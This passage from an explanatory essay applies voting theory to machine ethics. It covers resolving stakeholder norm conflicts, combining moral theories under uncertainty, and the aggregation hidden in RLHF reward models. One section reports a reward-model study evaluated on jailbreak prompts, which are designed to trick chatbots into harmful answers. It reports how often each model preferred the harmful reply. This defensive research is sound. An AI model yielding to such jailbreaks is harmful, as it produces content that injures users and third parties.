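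The recommendation depends on which conclusions the designers treat as incompatible. In the example, protecting privacy conflicts with complying with the law but not with complying with the GDPR, which is itself a law about protecting personal data.

### When the stakeholders still disagree

At the fourth level, the law overrides the users, so calling the result an agreement is a bit generous. Whoever wrote the Jiminy's own norms decided that the law would prevail, and Liao and colleagues take those norms as given.

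Even the fourth level can leave several incompatible positions, or none. Liao and colleagues suggest that the Jiminy could then let the agent choose any available action, or select a group of positions whose obligations do not conflict and pass those obligations to the agent. They regard the second option as more constructive but more biased, and do not say how to select the group. In a summary with the same title, Liao, Pardo and colleagues add that designers could specify a default for each situation, because the Jiminy only handles situations someone has identified in advance.

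A device's stakeholders may change during its lifetime, which is the summary's reason for using a Jiminy instead of having the designers settle all these situations in advance. With a Jiminy, designers can add or remove a stakeholder's norms and trace who supported each decision.

Time may also run out before the system reaches agreement. Each level can add arguments or attacks, and the number of positions to consider may grow exponentially. For self-driving cars, Liao and colleagues propose moving up the levels until a deadline and then using the best recommendation found so far. In less urgent but sensitive cases, the stakeholders might prefer to stop at the first level that resolves the conflict, so that the system ranks stakeholders only if it has to.

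### Reasons from an online forum

The Jiminy requires stakeholders to state their norms formally, but most people give their reasons in ordinary language. Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, tried to extract such reasons from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole and combine them. Posters describe a conflict in their lives, and commenters judge whether the poster, the other side, both or neither is at fault. After 18 hours, the verdict in the highest-scoring comment becomes the forum's official verdict.

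The researchers started with an archive of more than 30,000 posts and selected 600 on which commenters strongly disagreed. A language model, GPT-5.1, read each top-level comment and recorded whether it implied that the poster had caused harm, intended it, shown empathy or apologised. It also rated the comment from 1 to 5 on five aspects of quality, which determined how much weight the comment received:

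- weight on harm and intent = (justification + deliberation) × lack of bias
- weight on empathy and apology = (ethical principle + fairness) × lack of bias

A solver called Z3 then found the set of answers to the four questions that minimised the total weight of contradicted comments. In the paper's illustration, one expert comment with a weight of 50 prevails over ten poor ones with a weight of 5 each, although both sides total 50 and would tie under the formula.

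Fixed rules turn the four answers into a verdict. The poster is not at fault if there was no harm, and is at fault if the harm was intentional. If the harm was accidental, nobody is at fault if the poster showed empathy or apologised; otherwise, everyone is. Blaming everyone is odd, because the program never examines what anyone else did, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge.

The program changed the forum's verdict on 372 of the 600 posts, or 62 per cent, most often from "not at fault" to "at fault". Three reviewers who had not seen the forum's verdicts assessed 50 of the posts, and the program's verdicts matched theirs 86 per cent of the time. In a separate check of 400 comments, reviewers agreed with the language model's reading 81 per cent of the time.

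Munir and colleagues present this as an improvement on majority voting, but their "majority" verdict comes from a single popular comment. The 86 per cent figure suggests that the program does better than this comment, though the reviewers were a small and fairly homogeneous group. The paper does not compare the program with a simple count of the commenters' verdicts, so we cannot tell how much the quality ratings and the solver contributed.

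The solver also does less than the paper's description of logical constraints suggests. No constraint links the four questions, so minimising the total contradicted weight is the same as taking a separate weighted vote on each. The fixed rules then derive the verdict from the results. This is a premise-based procedure, and it can produce the same conflict as in the care home. For example, of three comments with equal weight, one might imply that the poster caused harm intentionally, another that the harm was accidental, and the third that the poster meant to cause harm but did not. The program would find both harm and intent and blame the poster, although under its rules only one of the three comments supports that verdict. This could account for some of the shift towards blame, but the paper does not report how often it happened.

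## What if the agent is uncertain which moral theory is right?

The nurse, the daughter and the manufacturer disagreed about locking the care home's door, but each held a definite view. A single person, such as a designer deciding how a robot should behave, can also be undecided between moral views. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about facts, because someone may know exactly what each option would lead to and still not know whether utilitarianism is correct.

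To represent moral uncertainty, a designer gives each theory a *credence*, which is how likely the theory is to be right. The credences add up to 1. The agent then has to turn the theories' rankings of the same options into one choice, as in an election where the theories are the voters and their credences are the weights of their votes. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism can therefore use the same calculation as one that serves a town where 60 per cent of people are utilitarians. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) suggests that credences could come from either the designer's own beliefs or a survey of stakeholders.

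Weighing moral theories is still morally different from counting people's votes. A designer who concludes from a good argument that a theory is false can stop counting it without being unfair to anyone, but people should keep their votes even when someone refutes their views.

### Three rules

Suppose a care robot discovers that a patient has secretly stopped taking his medicine. It can say nothing (A), urge him to tell his doctor (B) or tell the doctor itself (C). Its designer takes three theories seriously. The last three columns use made-up numbers to show how strongly each theory supports each option, which philosophers call the option's *choiceworthiness*.

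| Theory | Credence | Ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the patient's choices | 0.40 | A, B, C | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Protect health above all | 0.25 | C, B, A | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The simplest rule, known as "my favourite theory", is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Under this rule, the robot says nothing, although theories with a combined credence of 0.60 rank that option last. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the rule's result also depends on how we count theories. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that some form of utilitarianism is true may divide that credence equally among ten versions of it. Each version then has 9 per cent, so a 10 per cent credence in egoism makes egoism the favourite.

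The philosopher Will MacAskill, in the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, favours a Borda count with the theories as voters. Here each theory gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. We multiply the points by the theory's credence and add up the results:

- A: 0.40 × 2 = 0.80
- B: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.35
- C: 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.85

The robot urges the patient to tell his doctor. Dividing a theory into versions with the same ranking makes no difference, because the versions' credences add up to the credence of the original theory. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* considers Borda voting for AI systems in societies whose members hold different values.

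The Borda count needs only rankings, but it treats every step in a ranking as equally large. Tarsney (2019), *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, includes this among its objections and proposes a rule that compares options in pairs. B also wins under pairwise comparison here, since theories with a combined credence of 0.60 rank it above A and theories with a combined credence of 0.75 rank it above C.

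The third rule uses the choiceworthiness scores themselves. It picks the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*, which is the sum of the option's scores, each multiplied by the agent's credence in the theory that assigns it. For B this is 0.40 × 7 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 7.55, compared with 4 for A and 5.3 for C, so B wins again.

The case for this rule comes from decisions under factual uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a doctor with three drugs for a minor skin complaint. One will bring partial relief, one is a complete cure and one is fatal, but she cannot tell the last two apart. She should prescribe the first drug, even though it is certain not to be the best of the three. If moral uncertainty works the same way, an agent may sometimes have to choose an option that none of its theories ranks first,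 which "my favourite theory" never allows.

### Comparing stakes between theories

Expected choiceworthiness requires all the theories to use the same scale. If we multiply the first theory's scores by 10, A scores highest, with 40 against 32.75 for B. If we multiply the third theory's scores by 10 instead, C scores highest, with 27.8 against 18.8 for B. Neither change affects how any theory ranks the options or the relative sizes of the gaps between its scores. There is no agreed way to convert a violation of a patient's autonomy into units of utilitarian welfare.

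One theory can also dominate the others even when the agent has little credence in it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot with time to deal with only one of two burning rooms. The right room contains a collapsed person, and the left room has four listed residents, with a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 0.01 in a deontological theory, which scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot chooses the right room, as the deontological theory recommends, despite having almost no credence in that theory.

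Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness is always open to this. Given any set of theories and options, and any credence however small, someone could add theories that determine the ranking while having no more than that credence in total. They suggest replacing the average with a trimmed average, which drops the most extreme scores, or with the median, which no group of theories with a total credence below one half can systematically dominate this way. They acknowledge the median's drawback, which is that once a theory has a credence above one half, the result depends on that theory alone, whatever is at stake.

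Another proposal is to give every theory the same variance, a measure of how widely scores are spread. We subtract the theory's average score from each of its scores and divide by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. In the medicine example, the weighted totals are then −0.38 for A, 0.45 for B and −0.07 for C. Multiplying a theory's scores by 10 no longer matters, because its standard deviation also grows tenfold.

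The objection is that this favours theories on which little is at stake. Newberry and Ord describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her largest credence, 40 per cent, is in the view that only human welfare matters, on which the choice affects little more than how much she enjoys dinner. On some of her other views, it involves killing an animal that matters morally. If she equalises the variances over these three meals, the human-centred view gets as much influence per unit of credence as the views on which a life is at stake. Szabo and colleagues likewise argue that differences in magnitude between theories "cannot be simply 'normalised away'", since some theories do imply that more is at stake.

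With only two options, equalising the variances removes the effect of stakes. Each theory that isn't indifferent gives one option +1 and the other −1, so the option with more total credence behind it always wins. The weighted Borda count gives the same result.

An agent that ignores stakes can make a series of choices that is worse according to every theory it considers. Suppose it has equal credence in three theories and faces three yes-or-no choices. Each "yes" is worth 1 according to two of the theories and −10 according to the third, and a different theory assigns the −10 each time. Two of the three theories favour "yes" in every choice, so the agent says "yes" each time. But according to each theory, the whole sequence is worth 1 + 1 − 10 = −8, while saying "no" three times is worth 0. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this kind of problem affects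 "my favourite theory", the Borda count and variance normalisation, because all of them avoid comparing value between theories.

### A parliament of theories

People who face a series of votes like this can make a deal. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that an uncertain person should imagine a *moral parliament* in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. In the three yes-or-no choices, they could all agree to vote "no" each time.

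Newberry and Ord tentatively favour "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 40 per cent of the votes has a 40 per cent chance of being chosen. This protects minorities, because a majority cannot be sure of winning and so has a reason to offer a compromise.

In the medicine example, if every delegate votes for their own theory's favourite, the result is a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of A, 35 of B and 25 of C. On the first theory's scale, this lottery is worth 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 7 = 6.45, while B for certain is worth 7. B also beats the lottery on the other two theories' scales, by 10 to 5.5 and 5 to 4.25. All the delegates can therefore gain by agreeing to vote for B. No one has to compare scores between theories, because each delegate uses only one theory's scale. If B scored 6 on the first theory's scale, however, that theory's delegates would prefer the lottery, and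 the outcome would depend on what other deals the delegates could make. Newberry and Ord do not fully formalise the bargaining, so a programmer would have to do so.

Leaving moral decisions to chance is also risky. Ecoffet and Lehman consider an agent that could shut down the internet forever, and whose designer has a 0.1 per cent credence in a theory hostile to all technology. If the agent made each decision by a lottery weighted by credence, it would have a 63 per cent chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 decisions. Delegates for other theories might persuade the hostile theory's delegate not to vote for a shutdown by offering concessions on other issues, but they would have to succeed every time.

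### Trolley problems in reinforcement learning

Ecoffet and Lehman tested three ways of combining moral theories in reinforcement learning, giving each theory its own reward function. The agents moved around small grids based on trolley problems, in which a trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. Under utilitarianism, everyone harmed counts, while under deontology only harm that the agent causes counts.

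The first method maximises expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of the theories' rewards weighted by credence. In the second, *Nash voting*, each theory has a fixed budget of votes to spend over an episode, and a separate learning program casts them to maximise that theory's reward. The votes count in proportion to the theory's credence. The third, *variance voting*, equalises the variances of the theories' predicted future rewards. The table combines the experimental results with what follows from the definitions.

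| Method | Ignores a theory's choice of units | Responds to stakes | Can choose a compromise | Ignores an option nobody wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Nash voting | yes | not in a single dilemma | no | yes |
| Variance voting | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the basic dilemma, the agent can divert the trolley so that it hits one person instead of X people. An agent that has equal credence in each theory and maximises expected choiceworthiness diverts the trolley when X is more than 2. If the designer changes deontology's score for diverting from −1 to −10, the agent diverts only when X is more than 11.

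Nash voting gave the decision to the theory with the higher credence, regardless of how many people were on the track. With only one dilemma to vote on, neither program could benefit from saving votes. When each episode contained two dilemmas and the agent did not yet know the stakes of the second, the programs saved some votes if the first was minor.

Another task added the options of pushing a large man in front of the trolley or diverting it towards two people. Pushing him is the best option under utilitarianism, and doing nothing is best under deontology. Diverting the trolley towards two people is the natural compromise, since it harms only one more person than pushing the man and is much less bad under deontology. Variance voting chose this compromise when the credences were similar. Nash voting almost never did, because the stronger side could cast enough votes to get its first choice.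 Nash voting did occasionally choose the compromise if the programs had trained without knowing which theory they would face.

In Ecoffet and Lehman's version, variance voting responds to stakes because it averages the variance over all the situations the agent encounters, not just the current one. A theory therefore has more influence in situations where, by its own scoring, more is at stake than usual. But its influence also depends on options that no theory recommends. When they added a "doomsday" option, scored −300 by utilitarianism and −10 by deontology, the agent became much less willing to divert the trolley.

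We can see the size of this effect in a simplified version with a single choice, where X is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. When X is 10, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 37 per cent. With the doomsday option added, it does so only if that credence is above 78 per cent. The new option increases the spread of the utilitarian scores about 54 times but that of the deontological scores only 9 times, so after normalisation the difference between one victim and ten has little weight.

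Ecoffet and Lehman also found a problem with the learning method. In one task, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. With Q-learning, a standard technique, it often lied and then did not push him, which is worse than doing nothing according to deontology and no better according to utilitarianism. The utilitarian predictions were calculated as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, so they overvalued the lie. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by having the agent learn from the actions it would actually take next.

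These results come from tiny worlds and a single training run per experiment. Nash voting was often unstable, and in those cases Ecoffet and Lehman showed the result they judged closest to the equilibrium. They do not recommend one method over the others, and suspect that impossibility theorems like Arrow's make some trade-off unavoidable.

### Should credences depend on the situation?

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that an agent's credences should vary with the situation, rather than stay fixed as they have so far. A small robot with little time may predict consequences badly, which is a reason to rely less on utilitarian calculations. Rules work badly in unforeseen situations, as when a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance.

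In their model, each feature of the context assigns a number above 0 and up to 1 to every pair of an action and a theory. A low number means the theory's assessment of that action is unreliable in this context. For each action, the agent multiplies each theory's original credence by the numbers for that pair, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A theory's credence can therefore differ between actions.

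Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of such methods violates weak Pareto, so the combined ranking can reverse a preference that every theory shares. The class has two defining conditions:

- The context can change the original credences into any others.
- If some theory's score for action a is higher than some theory's score for action b, then there are credences for the two actions that put a above b overall.

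The proof takes a case where every theory prefers b to a, but one theory's score for a is higher than another theory's score for b. The second condition implies that some credences make a rank first, and the first condition implies that some context produces those credences. Expected choiceworthiness meets the second condition because we can make it favour a by giving almost all the credence for a to the theory that scores a highly, and almost all the credence for b to the theory that scores b low.

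In one example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a supply of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. It starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which calculates the consequences of each act, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where they exist and calculates otherwise. The robot calculates badly, so every assessment based on calculation gets a weight of 0.1. Only the two-level theory's assessment of the right room gets a weight of 1, because it comes from a rule about saving lives. For the right room, the credences become 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, or about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. For the left room, both credences are multiplied by 0.1, so rescaling returns them to 0.6 and 0.4.

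| | Left room: credence × score | Right room: credence × score |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 × 1 | 0.13 × 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 × 4 | 0.87 × 3 |
| **Total** | **2.2** | **2.61** |

The robot goes to the right room, although both theories prefer the left.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when we combine the groups. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a university with two departments. The harder department admits 12 of 60 women and none of 13 men. The easier one admits 32 of 40 women and 52 of 87 men. Women have a higher admission rate in both departments, but the university admits 52 men and 44 women, because most of the men applied to the easier department. These numbers correspond to the robot's, with the departments representing the theories, women and men the left and right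 rooms, and the shares of applicants the credences.

Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not a problem, and that methods which ignore context are too limited. The analogy with university admissions seems to support the opposite conclusion. When the combined admission figures mislead us about whether a university treats women fairly, we correct the mistake by looking at each department separately. Looking at each theory separately in the same way means trusting their unanimous preference for the left room.

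The robot's choice also depends on the zero point of each theory's scale. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, they become 1 and 0, and the left room wins by 1 to 0. With fixed credences, this kind of change never affects the ranking, because it lowers every option's total by the same amount. An agent could adjust each theory's credence once for the whole decision, instead of separately for each action, and so take context into account while still respecting unanimity. It could also leave the credences alone and include its doubts about the consequences in the scores, since being bad at predicting whether people will need the insulin is a reason to doubt the prediction rather than utilitarianism.

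## What does voting theory imply for training on human feedback?

When companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a chatbot's responses, and a program turns their choices into a reward for the chatbot to maximise. This combines many people's views, but the rule for combining them is implicit in the statistical method, whereas a designer who combines moral theories has to list the theories and choose a rule.

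### From comparisons to rewards

RLHF has three steps:

1. People called annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A program uses their choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives every response a number.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to produce responses with higher rewards, while keeping it close to its original behaviour.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the random-utility model that predicted people's votes on driverless cars. If responses a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), the probability that an annotator chooses a is

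P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If a's score is 1 higher than the alternative's, annotators choose a 73 per cent of the time. As in the earlier model, the program searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

This model describes a single person whose choices are slightly random. But the data come from many people, who may disagree because their values differ, and the program pools their choices without knowing who made which. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that the result represents a "mythical user". The program is doing social aggregation, because it turns many people's preferences into one ranking of the responses.

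### The hidden Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this procedure ranks responses by their Borda scores. Suppose that, from best to worst, 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins, its Borda score averaged over annotators, and its reward under the Bradley–Terry model when C's reward is set to 0.

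| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of people choose B over A, but only 40 per cent do.

In the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because otherwise changing its reward would improve the fit. A response with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so it also has more predicted wins overall. Ranking the responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, which is the Borda order.

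The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any reward to any response, and annotators who compare every pair equally often. The last assumption is important because whoever chooses which responses to show together can change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. For example, if annotators compared A with B exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B would get equal rewards, and if they compared them even more often, A would come first.

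B is arguably the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last and 40 per cent rank A last. But the Borda count rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall below 1.2 and A would win.

### When the data leave out why people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator is. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often.

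Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers utility by 1 unit for each high-income student (80 per cent of the total) and raises it by 20 units for each low-income student. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but mentioning the grants loses the comparison by 80 to 20. The choices would be the same if low-income students gained only 1 unit each. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these. The Bradley–Terry method does recover it if the hidden influences amount to the same kind of random noise for every response, but the effect of income differs between responses.

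They suggest having the reward model estimate a range of possible utilities for each response, so that the designer can treat a wide range as a sign of hidden disagreement. They tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some annotators were instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The reward models, which were based on a language model, had no information about which instruction applied to each comparison. The test used "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

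| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with ranges and caution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model scores each response by nearly the worst utility in its range, so a very helpful but harmful response gets a low score. The benefit comes from the caution, because the same model without it scored the harmful response higher 32.1 per cent of the time. These figures describe the reward models' preferences, and a chatbot trained with those models might behave differently.

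### Axioms for reward models

A real reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it cannot give each one an arbitrary number. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that each annotator's own preferences have this form too. They consider two axioms:

- *Pareto optimality*: if every annotator prefers a to b, then a gets a higher reward.
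- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority's preferences on all the pairs form a ranking, and some weighted sum produces that ranking, then the rewards follow it.

The second axiom fails in the example with A, B and C, where the majority's ranking is A, B, C. Pareto optimality is a much weaker requirement, and the Bradley–Terry method satisfies it when the rewards can be any numbers. Ge and colleagues prove that when the rewards are weighted sums, the method can violate both axioms, and so can any method that minimises a loss function from a broad class that includes the standard ones. This holds even if every annotator supplies a complete ranking.

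It seems strange that a program could go against a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain it with a case that needs only one annotator. Suppose she scores responses as 0.5 × detail + politeness, and compares three of them:

| Response | Detail | Politeness | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
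| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

She prefers c to b. Suppose also that the squares of the program's weights for detail and politeness must add up to 1, so a larger weight on one leaves less for the other. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which is far more detailed than b or c, so the program fits the comparisons best by putting nearly all the weight on detail. The best weights are almost 1 for detail and about 0.06 for politeness, and they give b a higher score than c.

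Programs do not usually have exactly this limit, but disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. If some prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, a large difference in reward fits one group's preferences well and the other's very badly, so the program keeps the weights small.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, based on the Copeland score, which is the number of other responses that a response beats by a majority. The rule considers only rankings that some weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From these, it puts the response with the highest possible Copeland score first, then the highest possible second, and so on. It satisfies both axioms and runs in polynomial time. In the example with three responses, A has a Copeland score of 2, B of 1 and C of 0, so the rule ranks them A, B, C if some weighted sum can produce that order. Ge and colleagues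 describe their results as theoretical and say they were not trying to outperform existing training methods.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead writes the axioms as constraints in a linear program. If majority preferences form cycles, the method drops some of those preferences to break the cycles, but never a unanimous one. Any rewards that meet the constraints satisfy both axioms and rank first any response that beats each of the others by majority vote.

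Hollender and Kraiczy prove that standard training can violate Pareto optimality even when the reward model is more flexible than a weighted sum of features. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one and suitable limits on their weights. They also prove that, for weighted sums and under some further assumptions, standard training satisfies Pareto optimality if the differences between paired responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. No real dataset is like this, but the result suggests that developers could avoid some violations by choosing comparisons more carefully.

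Hollender and Kraiczy also apply these results to training based on written principles, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, by treating each principle as a voter. If Pareto optimality is violated, a response can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic. This seems worse than overruling a large group of annotators who happen to agree, because a developer with only a few principles presumably expects the chatbot to follow them when they all favour the same response.

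### Near-duplicate responses

Chatbots often produce several responses that differ only in a few words, and under the Borda count these near-duplicates can change the result. Suppose we add three near-copies of B to the original example, and people choose between B and each copy at random. A beats each of the five other responses by 60 to 40, so its score rises to 5 × 0.6 = 3.0. B wins only half of its comparisons with its copies, so its score rises to 0.4 + 1.0 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.9. A now gets the highest reward only because the dataset contains more versions of B.

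In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method robust if adding a close enough copy of a response barely changes the rewards. They prove that the standard method is not robust and propose one that is. It weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other in the dataset. Copies split this share, so in the example B and its three copies would together count about as much as B did alone, and B would win again.

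Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the responses and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romantic descriptions got the highest average reward in the original dataset, but descriptions of art did once the dataset included extra near-copies. With the weighted method, the rewards hardly changed. The researchers do not claim that this shows how often duplicates cause trouble in practice.

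The proof assumes that people value similar responses similarly. Whether this holds depends on how the program measures similarity. "Take the tablets with alcohol" and "Do not take the tablets with alcohol" share most of their words, and a program that treated them as copies would give too little weight to the difference between them.

### How much welfare can be lost?

The axioms can show whether a method can go wrong, but not how badly. Gölz and colleagues measure this by a method's *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. In their model, each person assigns each response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. The parameter β controls how closely people's choices follow their utilities. With β = 5, someone who values one response at 1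 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

Some loss of utility is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5, a fifth of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, and the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group chooses a over another response about 99 per cent of the time, and the second group, whose preference against it is mild, does so about 38 per cent of the time. So a wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 50 per cent of its comparisons, as does every other response. With one comparison from each person, the data look as if everyone chose at random. But the average utility of a is 0.2, and that of any other response is 0.08. If there are many responses, a method that cannot tell which one is a will usually pick another and lose more than half of the available utility.

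Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β = 5. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It does without a reward model and looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mix. In the example with A, B and C, it always chooses A. For the Borda count, and so for RLHF with no limit on how far the chatbot can move from its original behaviour, they prove only that the distortion is at most the square of this bound, or about 6.4. They also prove that the Borda count does worse than Nash learning in the worst case.

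In practice, developers limit how far the chatbot can move from its original behaviour, and RLHF can then do much worse. Suppose that most comparisons involve a response c that the original chatbot almost never gives. The program fits the rewards mainly to those comparisons and may put the other two responses, a and b, in the wrong order. Because the chatbot has to stay close to its original behaviour, it cannot switch to c and must in effect choose between a and b. If the order is wrong, it chooses the wrong one. In cases like this, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do if the compared responses come from the original chatbot itself, which would avoid this mismatch.

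The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between pairs of anonymous responses. In the worst case, the top model could give users much less utility on average than a lower-ranked one. The ranking also depends on which models the site pairs most often, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more than others. These worst-case results don't show that the current ranking is badly wrong.

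### Voting on whole policies

Distortion assumes that we can put everyone's utilities on a common scale and that the average is what matters. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) tries to do without a common scale. It considers an agent in a Markov decision process whose stakeholders each have their own reward function. Adding up these rewards would cause the same problem as adding up the scores of rival moral theories, since doubling one person's rewards could change the agent's policy.

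A vote on policies would not depend on the scale, but there are far too many policies to list. The paper's test case has five warehouses, each in one of three conditions, and an agent that can inspect one warehouse at a time or do nothing. That gives 243 states, six actions and about 10¹⁸⁹ policies, not counting random ones.

Alamdari and colleagues therefore measure volume instead of counting. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible descriptions form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, and a policy's score for a person is the fraction of the solid's volume taken up by policies the person likes no better. The Borda count chooses the policy with the highest total score. A second rule, *max-quantile*, chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everyone a score of at least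 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Finding the policy that is the first choice of the most people is computationally hard, even approximately, though solvers could handle the test case.

In simulations, the Gini index measured how unequally the rules treated people. Each person's results were first rescaled so that their worst policy was worth 0 and their best was worth 1.

| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
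|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Help the worst-off first | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The first two rules did badly because the simulation gave people rewards on different scales, and the measure of inequality removed those differences. As with moral theories, removing them is fair only if the scales are arbitrary, and not if one person's numbers are larger because an accident in their warehouse would kill someone.

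Duplicates also still affect volume to some extent. If a designer lists one action twice under different names, policies that use that action often take up more of the solid, and everyone's scores change.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 2023, Abhilash Mishra argued from results like Arrow's theorem that alignment by human feedback has "fundamental limitations". The theorem applies to basic RLHF, which combines annotators' rankings into a single ranking. When rewards can be any numbers and annotators compare all pairs equally often, the rewards rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, so the Arrow condition that fails is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

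Training on human feedback may still work, because developers can drop several of Arrow's assumptions. They can give up independence. They can also ask annotators how much better one response is than another, though they would then need a way to compare different people's ratings. A chatbot also doesn't need a complete ranking of its responses, and Nash learning chooses a mix of responses directly instead of ranking them. Users don't all need the same chatbot, either. A college adviser chatbot that knew students' incomes could mention Pell Grants to those who might qualify, without a vote on whether to mention them to everyone.

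Restricting people's preferences is another standard way around Arrow's theorem, but it helps less here than one might expect. Ge and colleagues assume that every annotator uses a weighted sum. They also require the result to be a weighted sum, and this second restriction makes standard training violate even Pareto optimality.

In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer and co-authors argued that social choice theory should guide how developers deal with diverse human feedback, including whom they ask, what they ask and how they combine the answers. They recommended robustness to duplicates, among other properties. The work on combining answers is the most developed, but most of it is still mathematics. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the reward model with ranges by training language models on real people's comparisons. Nash learning was also used with such comparisons to train a language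 model to summarise text. The weighting method for duplicates was tested with simulated annotators, and policy aggregation was tested in simulated warehouses. The Copeland rule was not tested.

A better voting rule would not help the students in the Pell Grant example if hardly any low-income students gave feedback. Developers could correct for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but only if they recorded which group each annotator belonged to.

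## Does aggregating people's views avoid taking a moral position?

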